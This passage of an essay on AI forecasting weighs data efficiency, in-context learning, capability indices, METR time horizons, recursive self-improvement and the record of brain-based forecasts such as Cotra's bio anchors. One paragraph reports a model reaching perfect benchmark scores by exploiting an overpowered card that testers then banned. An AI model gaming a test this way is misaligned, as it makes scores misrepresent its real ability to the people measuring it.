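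Choosing a fair comparison is also difficult. Someone who takes up programming at 18 has spent years reading, planning and following instructions, so the nearest counterpart is a pretrained model. Such models learned off-by-one addition from eight examples or fewer. To test Sutskever's claim, researchers would need to teach people and pretrained models a subject new to both and measure how much practice each needed. Patel remarked that models are already better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding. This is not evidence against Sutskever's claim, which is about how much practice models need to learn such skills.

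People may learn new skills such as programming from little data because those skills reuse older abilities. Newborns have a rough sense of number, and people had to plan sequences of actions long before anyone wrote a program. *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* models children's learning as the construction of small mental programs from general operations such as "repeat", "reverse", "count" and "if". A child born with these operations would have a head start in programming, even though computers didn't exist when humans evolved. But the researchers chose the operations, so the study doesn't show that children are born with them.

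In 2020 Anna Ivanova, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues scanned the brains of people reading computer code. The task mainly engaged regions that are active in many kinds of difficult thinking, and the regions that process language contributed little. This fits the idea of reuse, but what people reuse seems to be very general.

That is a problem for the reply, because the more new subjects an inherited ability helps with, the harder it is to distinguish from a better learning algorithm. An ability that speeds up algebra, chess, tax law and programming is close to what Sutskever had in mind. His opponents would need to show that people rely on something large and intricate, perhaps the spatial imagination that many mathematicians use. I think he is probably right that the advantage in recent skills is mostly general, but that doesn't mean it is simple or that anyone will find it soon.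 Sutskever says people are proof that learning this efficiently is possible, but he also allows that neurons may do more computation than we think, which would make it harder to achieve.

### Does the gap delay human-level AI?

The explanations differ in what developers would have to do about the gap.

| Main reason for the gap | How developers could close it | What a forecaster should expect |
|---|---|---|
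| A large and intricate inborn bias | Make up for it with data, or search for it at great cost | Early success where records are plentiful, long delays elsewhere |
| A better learning algorithm | Discover one | A date that is hard to predict, and fast progress afterwards |
| Richer, interactive experience | Collect video, robot data and records of people at work | Steady progress that depends on the cost of collecting data |
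| The wider knowledge that models need | They don't have to | No extra delay |
| More computation on each word | Train harder on the same text | Progress that follows the price of chips |

Several of these explanations are probably true. Breadth of knowledge best accounts for ordinary grammar, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on 100 million words can't learn a game from its rules.

Even a large gap in data efficiency may not matter if the data exist and somebody can pay for them. A model that needs thousands of times more practice than a student can still become the better programmer, because computers can set and check exercises continuously. The gap is therefore a poor reason to expect slow AI progress in mathematics and programming. The supply of text, however, is limited, and Sutskever doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. According to The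 Decoder (2025), he later added that current methods would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

Copies of a model can also pool what they learn, as Patel pointed out in the interview. Suppose a person learns a job in a year, or 2,000 working hours, and a model needs a thousand times as much experience. If 10,000 copies do the job at once and developers can train on everything they record, the model will have enough experience after 200 hours, or just over eight days of nonstop work.

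Pooling experience across many copies of an AI works for jobs that thousands of people do in much the same way, such as answering customers' questions. It fails where there is little experience to pool. A company may have only one factory, and a biologist may have to wait a year for the result of one experiment. More copies can't speed up the factory or the experiment, so a forecaster who expects AI to replace people in such work must assume it can learn from few examples, as people do.

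AI research falls somewhere in between. Small training experiments are quick and produce a score that a computer can check, while the largest runs take months and companies can afford only a few. If the small experiments are informative enough, models that need huge amounts of data could help find a more data-efficient algorithm. AI would then become data-efficient on the way to human level, and a forecaster shouldn't add the time people would need to find that algorithm alone to the forecast.

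## Whether learning inside trained models has brought sudden gains

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, described language models as learning in an outer loop, pretraining, and an inner loop, which it called in-context learning. The inner loop appeared because a network predicts text better if it can identify the kind of text it is processing.

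GPT-3 solved 77% of two-digit additions when the prompt contained only the question, and all of them when it also contained solved examples. A version with 13 billion weights, about a thirteenth of the size, got only about half right even with examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from the prompt or only recognises one from its training. If it mostly recognises tasks, learning from the prompt (the inner loop) can't add much to what the model learned in training (the outer loop).

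AI has therefore had a version of evolution's two levels since at least 2020. Small experiments and six years of progress now provide some evidence on whether the inner level has produced anything like the human leap.

### Sine waves and alphabets

Ku and colleagues compare learning in weights to evolution and learning in context to an animal's flexible traits. To find out when a network relies more on one than the other, they trained small transformers 819 times on two tasks.

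In the first task, the model saw ten points on a sine wave and had to predict the wave's height at another place. The researchers controlled how often the wave's size and position changed between training steps, and could also add noise to the ten points. In the second task, the model saw two handwritten characters, each labelled 0 or 1, and had to label another image of one of them. It could copy the label from the prompt or remember it from training, which meant memorising labels for 1,623 characters. The researchers controlled how often the true labels changed and how often the prompt gave a wrong one.

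To find out whether a model was relying on its prompt or its recent training, the researchers gave it prompts that contradicted that training. If the ten points in the prompt came from a different wave and the model's answer fitted that wave, the model was using the prompt.

Biological theory mostly predicted whether the models would end up relying on the prompt or on their weights, except in the case described earlier, where they went on copying labels from perfectly reliable prompts. It was less useful for predicting the order in which they learned to use each. In the character task with stable labels, models used the prompt first and gradually moved the labels into their weights. This resembles what biologists call genetic assimilation. In the 1950s Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, which made some of them grow wings without the usual cross-veins. He bred from those flies,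 and eventually their descendants grew such wings without the heat. But in the sine task, with a moderately stable wave, the models relied on their weights first and learned to use the prompt later.

Ku and colleagues explain the difference by how hard each method is to learn. Copying a label is easier than memorising the labels of 1,623 characters, but storing one typical sine wave is easier than fitting a new curve to ten points. They measured difficulty by adding up a model's errors over training in conditions where only one method could work, and models did start with the easier method. When they cut the number of characters to 100, which made memorising easier, the model started by memorising labels instead of copying them.

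The late switch in the sine task is the result most relevant to sudden gains. The researchers compare it to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. An inner learner can apparently take over quite late in training, and a developer who looked only at the early stages might not expect it. But this one could fit only sine waves, because training rewarded nothing else, so the switch changed how the model solved the task without enabling it to do other tasks. Ku and colleagues also claim only that the two systems respond alike to similar conditions, not that they share a mechanism.

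### Two speeds with nothing between them

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, argue that the inner and outer loops are the same kind of process running at different speeds. On their account, any part of a model that learns is compressing a stream of information. Pretraining compresses the whole training set into the weights, so they describe it as in-context learning with a very long context. When a trained transformer is in use, its attention layers adapt to every new token (an update frequency of infinity, in their terms), while the layers that store most of its knowledge never change (a frequency of zero).

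If the paper is right, developers can choose how much the two loops differ in speed. It presents a model called Hope, in which different blocks of memory update at different rates, so that something the fast blocks forget may survive in slower ones. It reports promising results on learning a new language and on long texts. Developers could fill the gap between the loops by adding one speed at a time and testing the effect of each, which evolution could not do with genes and brains. Working this way would make a sudden change less likely.

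Speed matters for forecasting, but so does whether an inner learner's work survives, because the learner can't build on work that is lost. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that improve the answer to one query, such as searching through many possible answers, from methods that leave the system changed. Most of the extra computation that models do in use is of the first kind. Keeping notes or a library of saved skills is of the second kind, even though the weights stay the same.

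Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has tested whether taking notes is enough for models to improve with practice. In its benchmark, models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated card-based board game, while taking notes. According to the benchmark's page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it. We would expect a person to improve with practice, but Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports little evidence that models do.

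In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts at the test by exploiting one overpowered card, which the testers then banned. The summary of that update, on Epoch's *Benjamin Ou* page of reports, doesn't show whether the model found the trick through practice or saw it at once. Finding it through practice would be a case of the inner loop working over many games, while seeing it at once would be another example of a newer model starting from a higher level.

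### The acceleration of 2024

If an inner learner had produced a sudden gain in ability, general measures should show it. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by only about four points in the 15 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which work through long chains of thought before they answer. It scored almost seven points more than the best model of that June. Since then, the best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, compared with six a year for non-reasoning models.

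Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether this is a real change of pace. The researchers fitted eight curves to the early part of each record and checked how well each predicted the following six months. One was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a definite date. On three of four measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best overall. Reasoning models brought a single jump and then progress two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

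This is the closest thing on record to an inner learner speeding up AI progress. Reasoning models do much more of their work within the context, and reinforcement learning trained them to do it well. But Epoch points out that developers also began using more computation to run models, and doing more reinforcement learning, at about the same time, so nobody can credit the change to any one of these alone. The speedup was also small compared with the human leap. The pace of AI progress roughly doubled or tripled with reasoning models, whereas Pope estimates that culture made human progress about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change.

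The three measures that sped up are also concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to write working code and can't use outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily fail to show a real change.

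### Horizons that outgrew the test

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead estimates the length of task that a model can complete half of the time. It measures length by how long skilled people take, and most of its tasks involve software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives this time horizon as 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

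These numbers rise very steeply on an ordinary graph, but come much closer to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling the same height. Epoch therefore used logarithms when it looked for acceleration. The line still bends upward somewhat. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 89 days since the start of 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

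In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. A model with a horizon of 20 hours and one with a horizon of 200 might look much the same. The measure therefore can't show whether there was a leap after early 2026, the period for which forecasters would most like to use it.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

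The most striking jump of 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which a system has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September. On this test alone, AI might seem to have gained the ability to learn within six months.

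Scores on other tests rose much less. Astra scored 167 on Epoch's index. A line rising 14 points a year from o1-mini would have reached about 164 by then, and Epoch's margins of error for recent models are about three points either way. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, gave Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its composite index, although Astra used only about a third as many tokens. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

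Simple arithmetic explains much of the contrast. In the model that Epoch used to build its mathematics index, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the AI, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 0.5 for each index point. An AI ten points below the question's difficulty then has a 0.7% chance of getting it right. At four points below, the chance is 12%, and at four points above it is 88%. At 14 points a year, ability takes only about seven months to cover those last eight points. If most of a test's questions are about equally hard, its score stays near zero for a long time, rises steeply and then levels off, while ability improves steadily throughout. A composite index combines easy tests with hard ones, so when one test is rising steeply, others have levelled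 off or haven't started to move.

The same formula can be applied to ARC-AGI-3. Opus 4.6 has an index score of 155 and Astra has 167. Fitting the curve to their two results gives a value of about 0.48 for *a* and predicts 11% for Opus 5, whose index score is 161.6. Opus 5 scored 30%. The upper end of Epoch's margin of error for its index score is 164.7, which would raise the prediction to about 35%, so steady progress could account for all three results. The results don't show that progress was steady, because a curve with two adjustable numbers will always fit two points.

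Part of a jump can also come from the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the context. The weights were identical, and the difference is larger than the whole gain from March to July. This is relevant to the comparison with evolution because managing the context means deciding what the inner learner keeps. Better memory within a task raised the score greatly, at least in these games.

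Something similar may be happening in other games. Epoch reported in October that frontier models, which could barely win *Slay the Spire* months earlier, win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and at most 20% at the hardest. A forecaster could call the same progress a leap or a modest start, depending on the setting.

A composite index would show the sudden gain across most subjects that Soares predicts, but it would hardly move after a leap in an ability that few of its tests measure, such as learning from long experience. The steady index is therefore good evidence against a broad leap up to September 2026, but weak evidence about whether models have become much better at learning.

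### AI that improves AI

AI progress could also speed up because a better AI model can help its developers build the next one. This has almost no counterpart in evolution, since a cleverer ape didn't make natural selection work any better. The nearest thing in biology is the Baldwin effect, which Ku and colleagues mention as a subject for future work. Animals that can learn may survive in a new environment long enough for selection to make the useful behaviour inborn. Learning speeds up selection in this way without changing how selection works.

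AI's part in the research has grown quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit whole files. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reads an OpenAI chart as showing that the median researcher there spent close to nothing on coding agents in February 2026 and about $600 a day in late August.

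Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong this feedback must be to sustain itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up even if neither the number of researchers nor the amount of training computation grew. In their main calculation, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than one.

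The first number is the return to research, or how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues set it at one, because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. The third number is how much ability rises with better algorithms. From Epoch's data, they estimate that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to the capabilities index. The second number is how much each extra index point adds to research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the three numbers to multiply to one. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

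Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose benefit was close to zero, and Claude Opus 4.8. A gain of 9% per point compounds to about a fourfold gain over 16 points.

Suppose somebody finds an improvement worth one index point. At 9%, the extra research it makes possible eventually yields a little over half a point more, which yields about a third of a point, and so on, for a total of a little over two points. At the 15% threshold, each point yields another whole point, so the gains continue indefinitely.

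The gap between 9% and the 15% threshold is less reassuring than it looks, because 9% is an average over 15 months. If productivity doubled during the last four of those 16 points, the recent figure would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. However, the true effect on research may be smaller than these figures suggest, since Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, and programming is only part of research.

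The threshold is uncertain as well. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of one, and the threshold falls to roughly 7%. Research effort has probably been growing faster than that lately, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Because these inputs are so uncertain, the calculation is more useful for deciding what companies should measure than for judging whether the feedback is already strong enough.

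In a note published by METR (2026), two researchers who worked on the paper say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper also describes how such an acceleration might begin and then fade. AI might help with only some of the algorithms a model needs. If training has two parts that each take half the computing time and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, training becomes only about twice as fast. Some improvements may help only in larger training runs, in which case companies would still need more chips. And AI might become very good at the narrow skill of improving algorithms while its other abilities improve slowly for lack of data.

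*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that can pick only the apples on the lower branches. The robot saves a lot of work at first, but a person still has to pick the remaining apples. METR tested something like this using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models a highly improved version and up to $10,000 each to spend, and they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. Most of the easy improvements had already been made, so the result is weak evidence of how useful the models would be on a new problem.

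It is also hard to tell from progress alone whether the feedback has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that improvements can start to amplify themselves before progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can be rapid without amplification. The straight line in Epoch's index could therefore mean that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, or that it has only just become strong enough.

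### What each argument expected

Soares's sharp left turn argument and Pope's rebuttal both predate reasoning models, so the record since then is a fair but not decisive test of both arguments.

| What has happened | Soares's argument | Pope's rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Models have learned in context since 2020 without a runaway inner learner | Allows it, if the threshold lies ahead | Predicted it |
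| Progress became two to three times faster in 2024 and then held steady | Allows it | Allows it |
| The clearest speed-up is in programming and mathematics | Counts slightly against it, since he expects broad gains | Fits his view that each field needs its own data |
| Scores on unfamiliar games rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months | Fits it, but he expects such gains in many fields at once | Allows it on a single test |
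| AI does a growing part of AI research | Allows it, but doesn't need it | Named it in advance as a way progress could speed up |

Pope has the better forecasting record so far. Most of his 2023 predictions about what would and wouldn't happen have held up. Soares's argument has not been refuted, mainly because it gives no date, but four years without the jump he describes should make it slightly less credible.

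The evidence on the breadth of the gains is also weaker than it seems. Progress looks fastest in programming and mathematics partly because those fields have good tests. Epoch has no index that would show an equally sudden improvement in judging business plans, for example.

A sudden broad gain may be harder to interpret now than it would have been in 2022. AI did little of the research then, so such a gain would have pointed to something inside the model. Now it could come from either the inner learner that Soares described or the research feedback that Pope allowed for. To tell which, forecasters would need to know whether the gain appeared within one training run or built up over several generations of models that had each helped to make the next.

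## How forecasts built on biological quantities have fared

For almost forty years, forecasters have used the brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Nobody can say which date is right until such AI exists, but one of the dates has passed, and some of the assumptions behind the others can now be checked.

### The computer that was fast enough

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated how much computing the retina does and scaled the result up to the whole brain. He got about 10^13 operations per second. He extended the steady trend in computer speed and projected that supercomputers would reach that figure by about 2010. He expected human-level AI at around the same time.

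The hardware arrived earlier than forecast. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10^13 operations per second in 2002, and by 2017 a single gaming graphics card could do the same. But the AI didn't arrive with the hardware, and in 2010 programs still struggled to tell a cat from a dog in a photograph.

Moravec went wrong in treating the speed of the machine as the only thing missing. Engineers also had to work out what to run on it, and the method that eventually worked uses an enormous amount of computation to train a model before it is useful. Few people could have foreseen that in 1988, when researchers couldn't get networks of more than a few layers to learn. Moravec's estimate of the brain was probably not the problem. Cotra's figure, 10^15, is a hundred times higher, and the fastest supercomputer reached it in 2008. When computing power grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimate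 moves the date by only a few years.

Other forecasters drew different dates from the same comparison. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), around 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each forecast a date in the late 2020s. Moravec had moved his forecast to 2040 the year before. Kurzweil and Legg may turn out to be right, but that would be weak evidence for the method, because when it can give 2010, the late 2020s or 2040, there is a good chance that one of those dates will be close.

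Karnofsky has defended Moravec's forecast as impressive for its time, because most people then assumed that human-level AI was too far off to think about. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, it will have taken 42 years from the time of the forecast, rather than the 22 Moravec predicted.

### An error that compounds

Cotra's report counted the computation needed to train a model, which Moravec had left out. She gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

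In February 2026, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* tried to explain why even the 2040s had come to look late. He thinks Cotra got most things right. As she expected, AI improved mainly because companies used more computation, and she came close on how much they would spend and how quickly chips would get cheaper. Her worst miss was algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for the same result. She assumed gains of about 30% a year, but they have been about 200%, so a given result needs a third as much computation each year as the year before.

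Forecasters multiply the computation in a training run by the efficiency of its algorithms and call the result effective compute. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model at Open Philanthropy, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's measurements put the growth at 10.7-fold. Algorithms improving faster than they expected account for about three quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale. Much of the rest comes from companies training their models for longer, which the two forecasters had ignored.

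The error grows every year. Over ten years, growth of 3.6-fold a year multiplies effective compute by about 370,000, while growth of 10.7-fold a year multiplies it by about 20 billion, some 54,000 times as much. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and from that starting point the two rates reach Cotra's anchors in very different years.

| What Cotra anchors on | Median (FLOP) | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
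|---|---|---|---|
| One human life, after adjustments | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| The genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of months or years | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

The later dates in both columns are too early, because no company can keep multiplying its spending every year. Cotra allowed for this limit. Still, the dates depend heavily on the growth rate. With faster growth, the date for the anchor she weighted most is ten years earlier. The choice of anchor also matters less, since the dates for the highest and lowest anchors are about 12 years apart, compared with 23 under slower growth.

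Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels photographs. By 2019, a network could do this with 1/44 as much. The requirement halved every 16 months on their fitted trend, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year.

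She then lowered the 68% figure, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at a score for labelling photographs but not at transformative AI, which might also need separate advances in language, vision and movement. This made her estimate less accurate, though 68% would also have been much too low. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2020 researchers had already found most of the easy ways to match AlexNet's performance with less computation, while the most advanced models still had far more room for improvement.

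### Two corrections, not one

Davidson's 2023 extension of the model lets AI speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model and got about 2030. Alexander concludes that with the right growth rates, Cotra's method would have given a forecast that looked remarkably good six years later.

Faster growth accounts for only part of the shift in Crox's forecast. His initial settings gave full automation of the economy in 2040, and faster growth alone brought this forward only to late 2034. He also replaced Davidson's estimate of the computation that automation requires, which followed Cotra's method and came to 10^36 FLOP. Crox instead guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work in AI research, estimated how much further effective compute would have to grow before AI could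 do all of it, and got 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

This second change alone would have moved the date from 2040 to 2032. Together the two changes gave late 2028. Crox's final figure of 2030 is roughly the average of several scenarios, some of which assume that growth slows. More than half of the improvement may therefore have come from dropping the requirement based on biology. His replacement is also a guess, since nobody had measured what share of AI research those systems could do, but it starts from existing machines.

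A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* thinks Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she left out a different factor, the help that AI would give to AI research, which Davidson later added. That omission can't explain the growth that Epoch AI measured up to 2025, because human researchers still did nearly all the work. It could explain why the remaining progress will take less time than Cotra's model implies. Since this explanation is mostly about future progress, it is compatible with the earlier one about past growth.

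### Whether bad anchors cancel out

A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong argues that the anchors were unsound from the start and that averaging them hid the problem. Its main example is the evolution anchor's reliance on nematodes, which the author thinks should have made Cotra doubt the process that produced all her estimates, not just the evolution anchor.

He imagines an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5% next year but also gives a 10% chance to the Second Coming and a 10% chance to the arrival of generous aliens. The median forecast stays sensible because the first would wipe out the economy and the second would multiply it, but a prime minister would still have good reason to distrust the 2.5%.

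He also explains why rough estimates often work. If someone multiplies five guesses, each too high or too low by a factor of two at random, some of the errors cancel, and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about five. But this works only when every guess is roughly right, and careful work on four of the quantities doesn't help if the fifth has nothing to do with the answer.

Alexander defends the average by noting that the most plausible anchor on its own gives nearly the same date, so the nematodes hardly affected the result. But that doesn't show that the remaining anchor is sound. Similarly, an economist who removes the two miracles is left with 2.5% and still has to justify it.

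Cotra argues that natural and engineered things tend to differ in performance by similar factors across fields, so the brain gives some idea of how large a comparable network must be. The commenter who blamed the missing speed-up finds this idea useful because it roughly worked on a few cases with known answers. He also calls the evidence small and fragile, since it fills an eight-page document. He would trust it more if somebody decided in advance what to measure, compared many more inventions with their natural counterparts, and checked whether the pattern already held in 1950 or 2000. Even so, he considers forecasts based on computation flawed but better than any other method people have tried.

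### Five hundred lifetimes of computation

Training runs have already passed Cotra's unadjusted lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4's training used about 20 times that much, and the largest run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the anchor. Her evolution anchor is about 200 trillion times larger than that run.

Developers have therefore gone well past the smallest anchor without reaching human level. One lifetime of computation is not enough with their present methods, though it might be enough with a better one. Moravec's mistake suggests some caution here. Computers matched his estimate of the brain's speed in 2002, and training runs had matched Cotra's estimate of its lifetime computation by 2023, but nobody could tell from either event how much knowledge engineers still lacked.

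The adjusted lifetime anchor has probably failed too. Its median of 10^28 FLOP assumes 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for five years, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times the median. Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight, so its failure would change her forecast very little.

Alexander goes further, saying METR's results rule out the anchor for a horizon of seconds because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training, while METR's concerns what a trained model can do. A model could learn from quick feedback and still be good at long tasks. The anchor for a horizon of seconds also has a median of 10^31 FLOP, about a hundred times the effective compute of the largest run, so developers have not yet tested it.

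The anchor for a horizon of months or years looks weaker because of an argument Cotra has since made in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026). She argues that very few tasks take a year in the way that fixing one bug takes an hour, and that most large software projects are like a school test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred short tasks. If AI agents could reliably do 80 hours of work, a team of them might make progress on projects of any size. She doubts this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project into pieces that separate so neatly might take two months. But if most long projects can be divided at all, developers may never need to train a model on year-long attempts.

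None of these comparisons tests the evolution anchor. It is an upper limit, so only a rerun of evolution that used 10^41 FLOP and still didn't produce human-level AI would disprove it.

### How the critics did

Several critics had noticed that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was weak. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist argued that her model mostly repeated an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. He added in passing that her estimate of algorithmic progress came from one paper about labelling photographs. Alexander thinks he was right about the estimate but wrong in his main argument. Marius Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, correctly expected faster algorithmic progress. He also objected that Cotra had used single values for important quantities instead of ranges. With a range for algorithmic progress, she would have seen how much the forecast date depended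 on it.

Yudkowsky attacked the same number in a dialogue he published in 2021. He argued that if better algorithms halve the computation needed every two or three years, then 15 years of progress reduce it only by a factor of about 50. Researchers using the methods of 2006 with 50 times the computation should then have been able to match the AI of 2021. He found this absurd, because researchers in 2006 could barely train a deep network. At the measured rate, the factor would be about 14 million. Even that may understate the change, since the older methods could not have produced some of the later results with any amount of computation.

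Yudkowsky also expected human-level AI earlier than Cotra did. He gave no probabilities for particular years, but Karnofsky read the dialogue as implying a median somewhere between 2025 and 2040. Most current forecasts fall in or near that range, and if they prove accurate, he was right that her forecast was too late. His main reason was that researchers would find a method that needed less compute long before 2050. Alexander judges that no new method has appeared and that the existing one succeeded sooner than Cotra expected. The LessWrong reply counts reasoning models as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because they improved AI without the hundredfold increase in training compute that had separated earlier GPT models. The disagreement is partly about how different a method has to be to count as new.

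Yudkowsky also made a more specific prediction in the dialogue. He suspected that the exact GPT design, enlarged to the size Cotra attributed to the brain and trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He thought it might match GPT-4 but not do much better. GPT-4 did not yet exist, so he could not say how capable a system his prediction allowed.

Today's models are far better than GPT-4, which counts against the prediction, but they don't test it cleanly because developers have also added reinforcement learning and long chains of thought and changed the networks. Nobody has trained a plain GPT with hundreds of trillions of weights, the size he was discussing. The best available evidence comes from models that don't use long reasoning. These kept improving on Epoch AI's index, more slowly than reasoning models but without levelling off, though better data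 and other new methods contributed to their gains. The prediction therefore looks doubtful but not refuted, and it was a poor guide to how useful systems built on the GPT design would become.

Yudkowsky's earlier dates were worse than Cotra's. In 1999, aged 19, he wrote that the most realistic estimate for AI that surpasses humanity was 2020, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He brings this up in the dialogue and says he should have answered that he didn't know.

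In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* he also charges that Open Philanthropy let its belief in a thirty-year wait determine where its money went. The commenter quoted above agrees that thirty years fairly summarizes the foundation's view in 2020, but doubts that the belief much affected grants for technical research, because funders tend to focus on the cases in which AI comes soon and their help matters most. An engineer who worked on Davidson's model adds that its basic version existed by December 2021, so the foundation's staff were working on a forecast of an earlier date within about a year of Cotra's report.

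### What forecasters measure now

Cotra now works at METR and bases her arguments on what AI systems can do. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all AI research by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. She gave a 5% chance to an AI that beats the world's best expert in every field, and she offered no median date for human-level AI. Her other forecasts mostly extended recent trends. She expected the best score on Epoch AI's index to be 169 by December, which looks close, since GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 by September.

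She did worse on METR's time horizon. When the best model had a horizon of almost five hours, she predicted that the figure would reach 24 hours by December. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Within weeks she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already felt much too low, and she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She kept her 10% probability of full automation in 2026 and said it was much more likely within three to five years. Her 2020 report and her 2026 forecast both assumed too slow a rate of growth, and the 2026 forecast was not based on biology.

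Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also rely on measurements of AI for their regular forecasts. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they predict when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Their calculation has the same form as Cotra's. It starts from a current level, applies a growth rate and finds when the result reaches a requirement. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. If ten more doublings are needed, this moves the forecast date 15 months earlier. Because Opus 4.6 impressed him, he also lowered the horizon an automated engineer would need from three years to one, which moves the date about six months earlier. The requirement is still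 a matter of judgement, but forecasters can check the growth rate whenever a new model comes out. They had no comparable way to check the supposed brain-based requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

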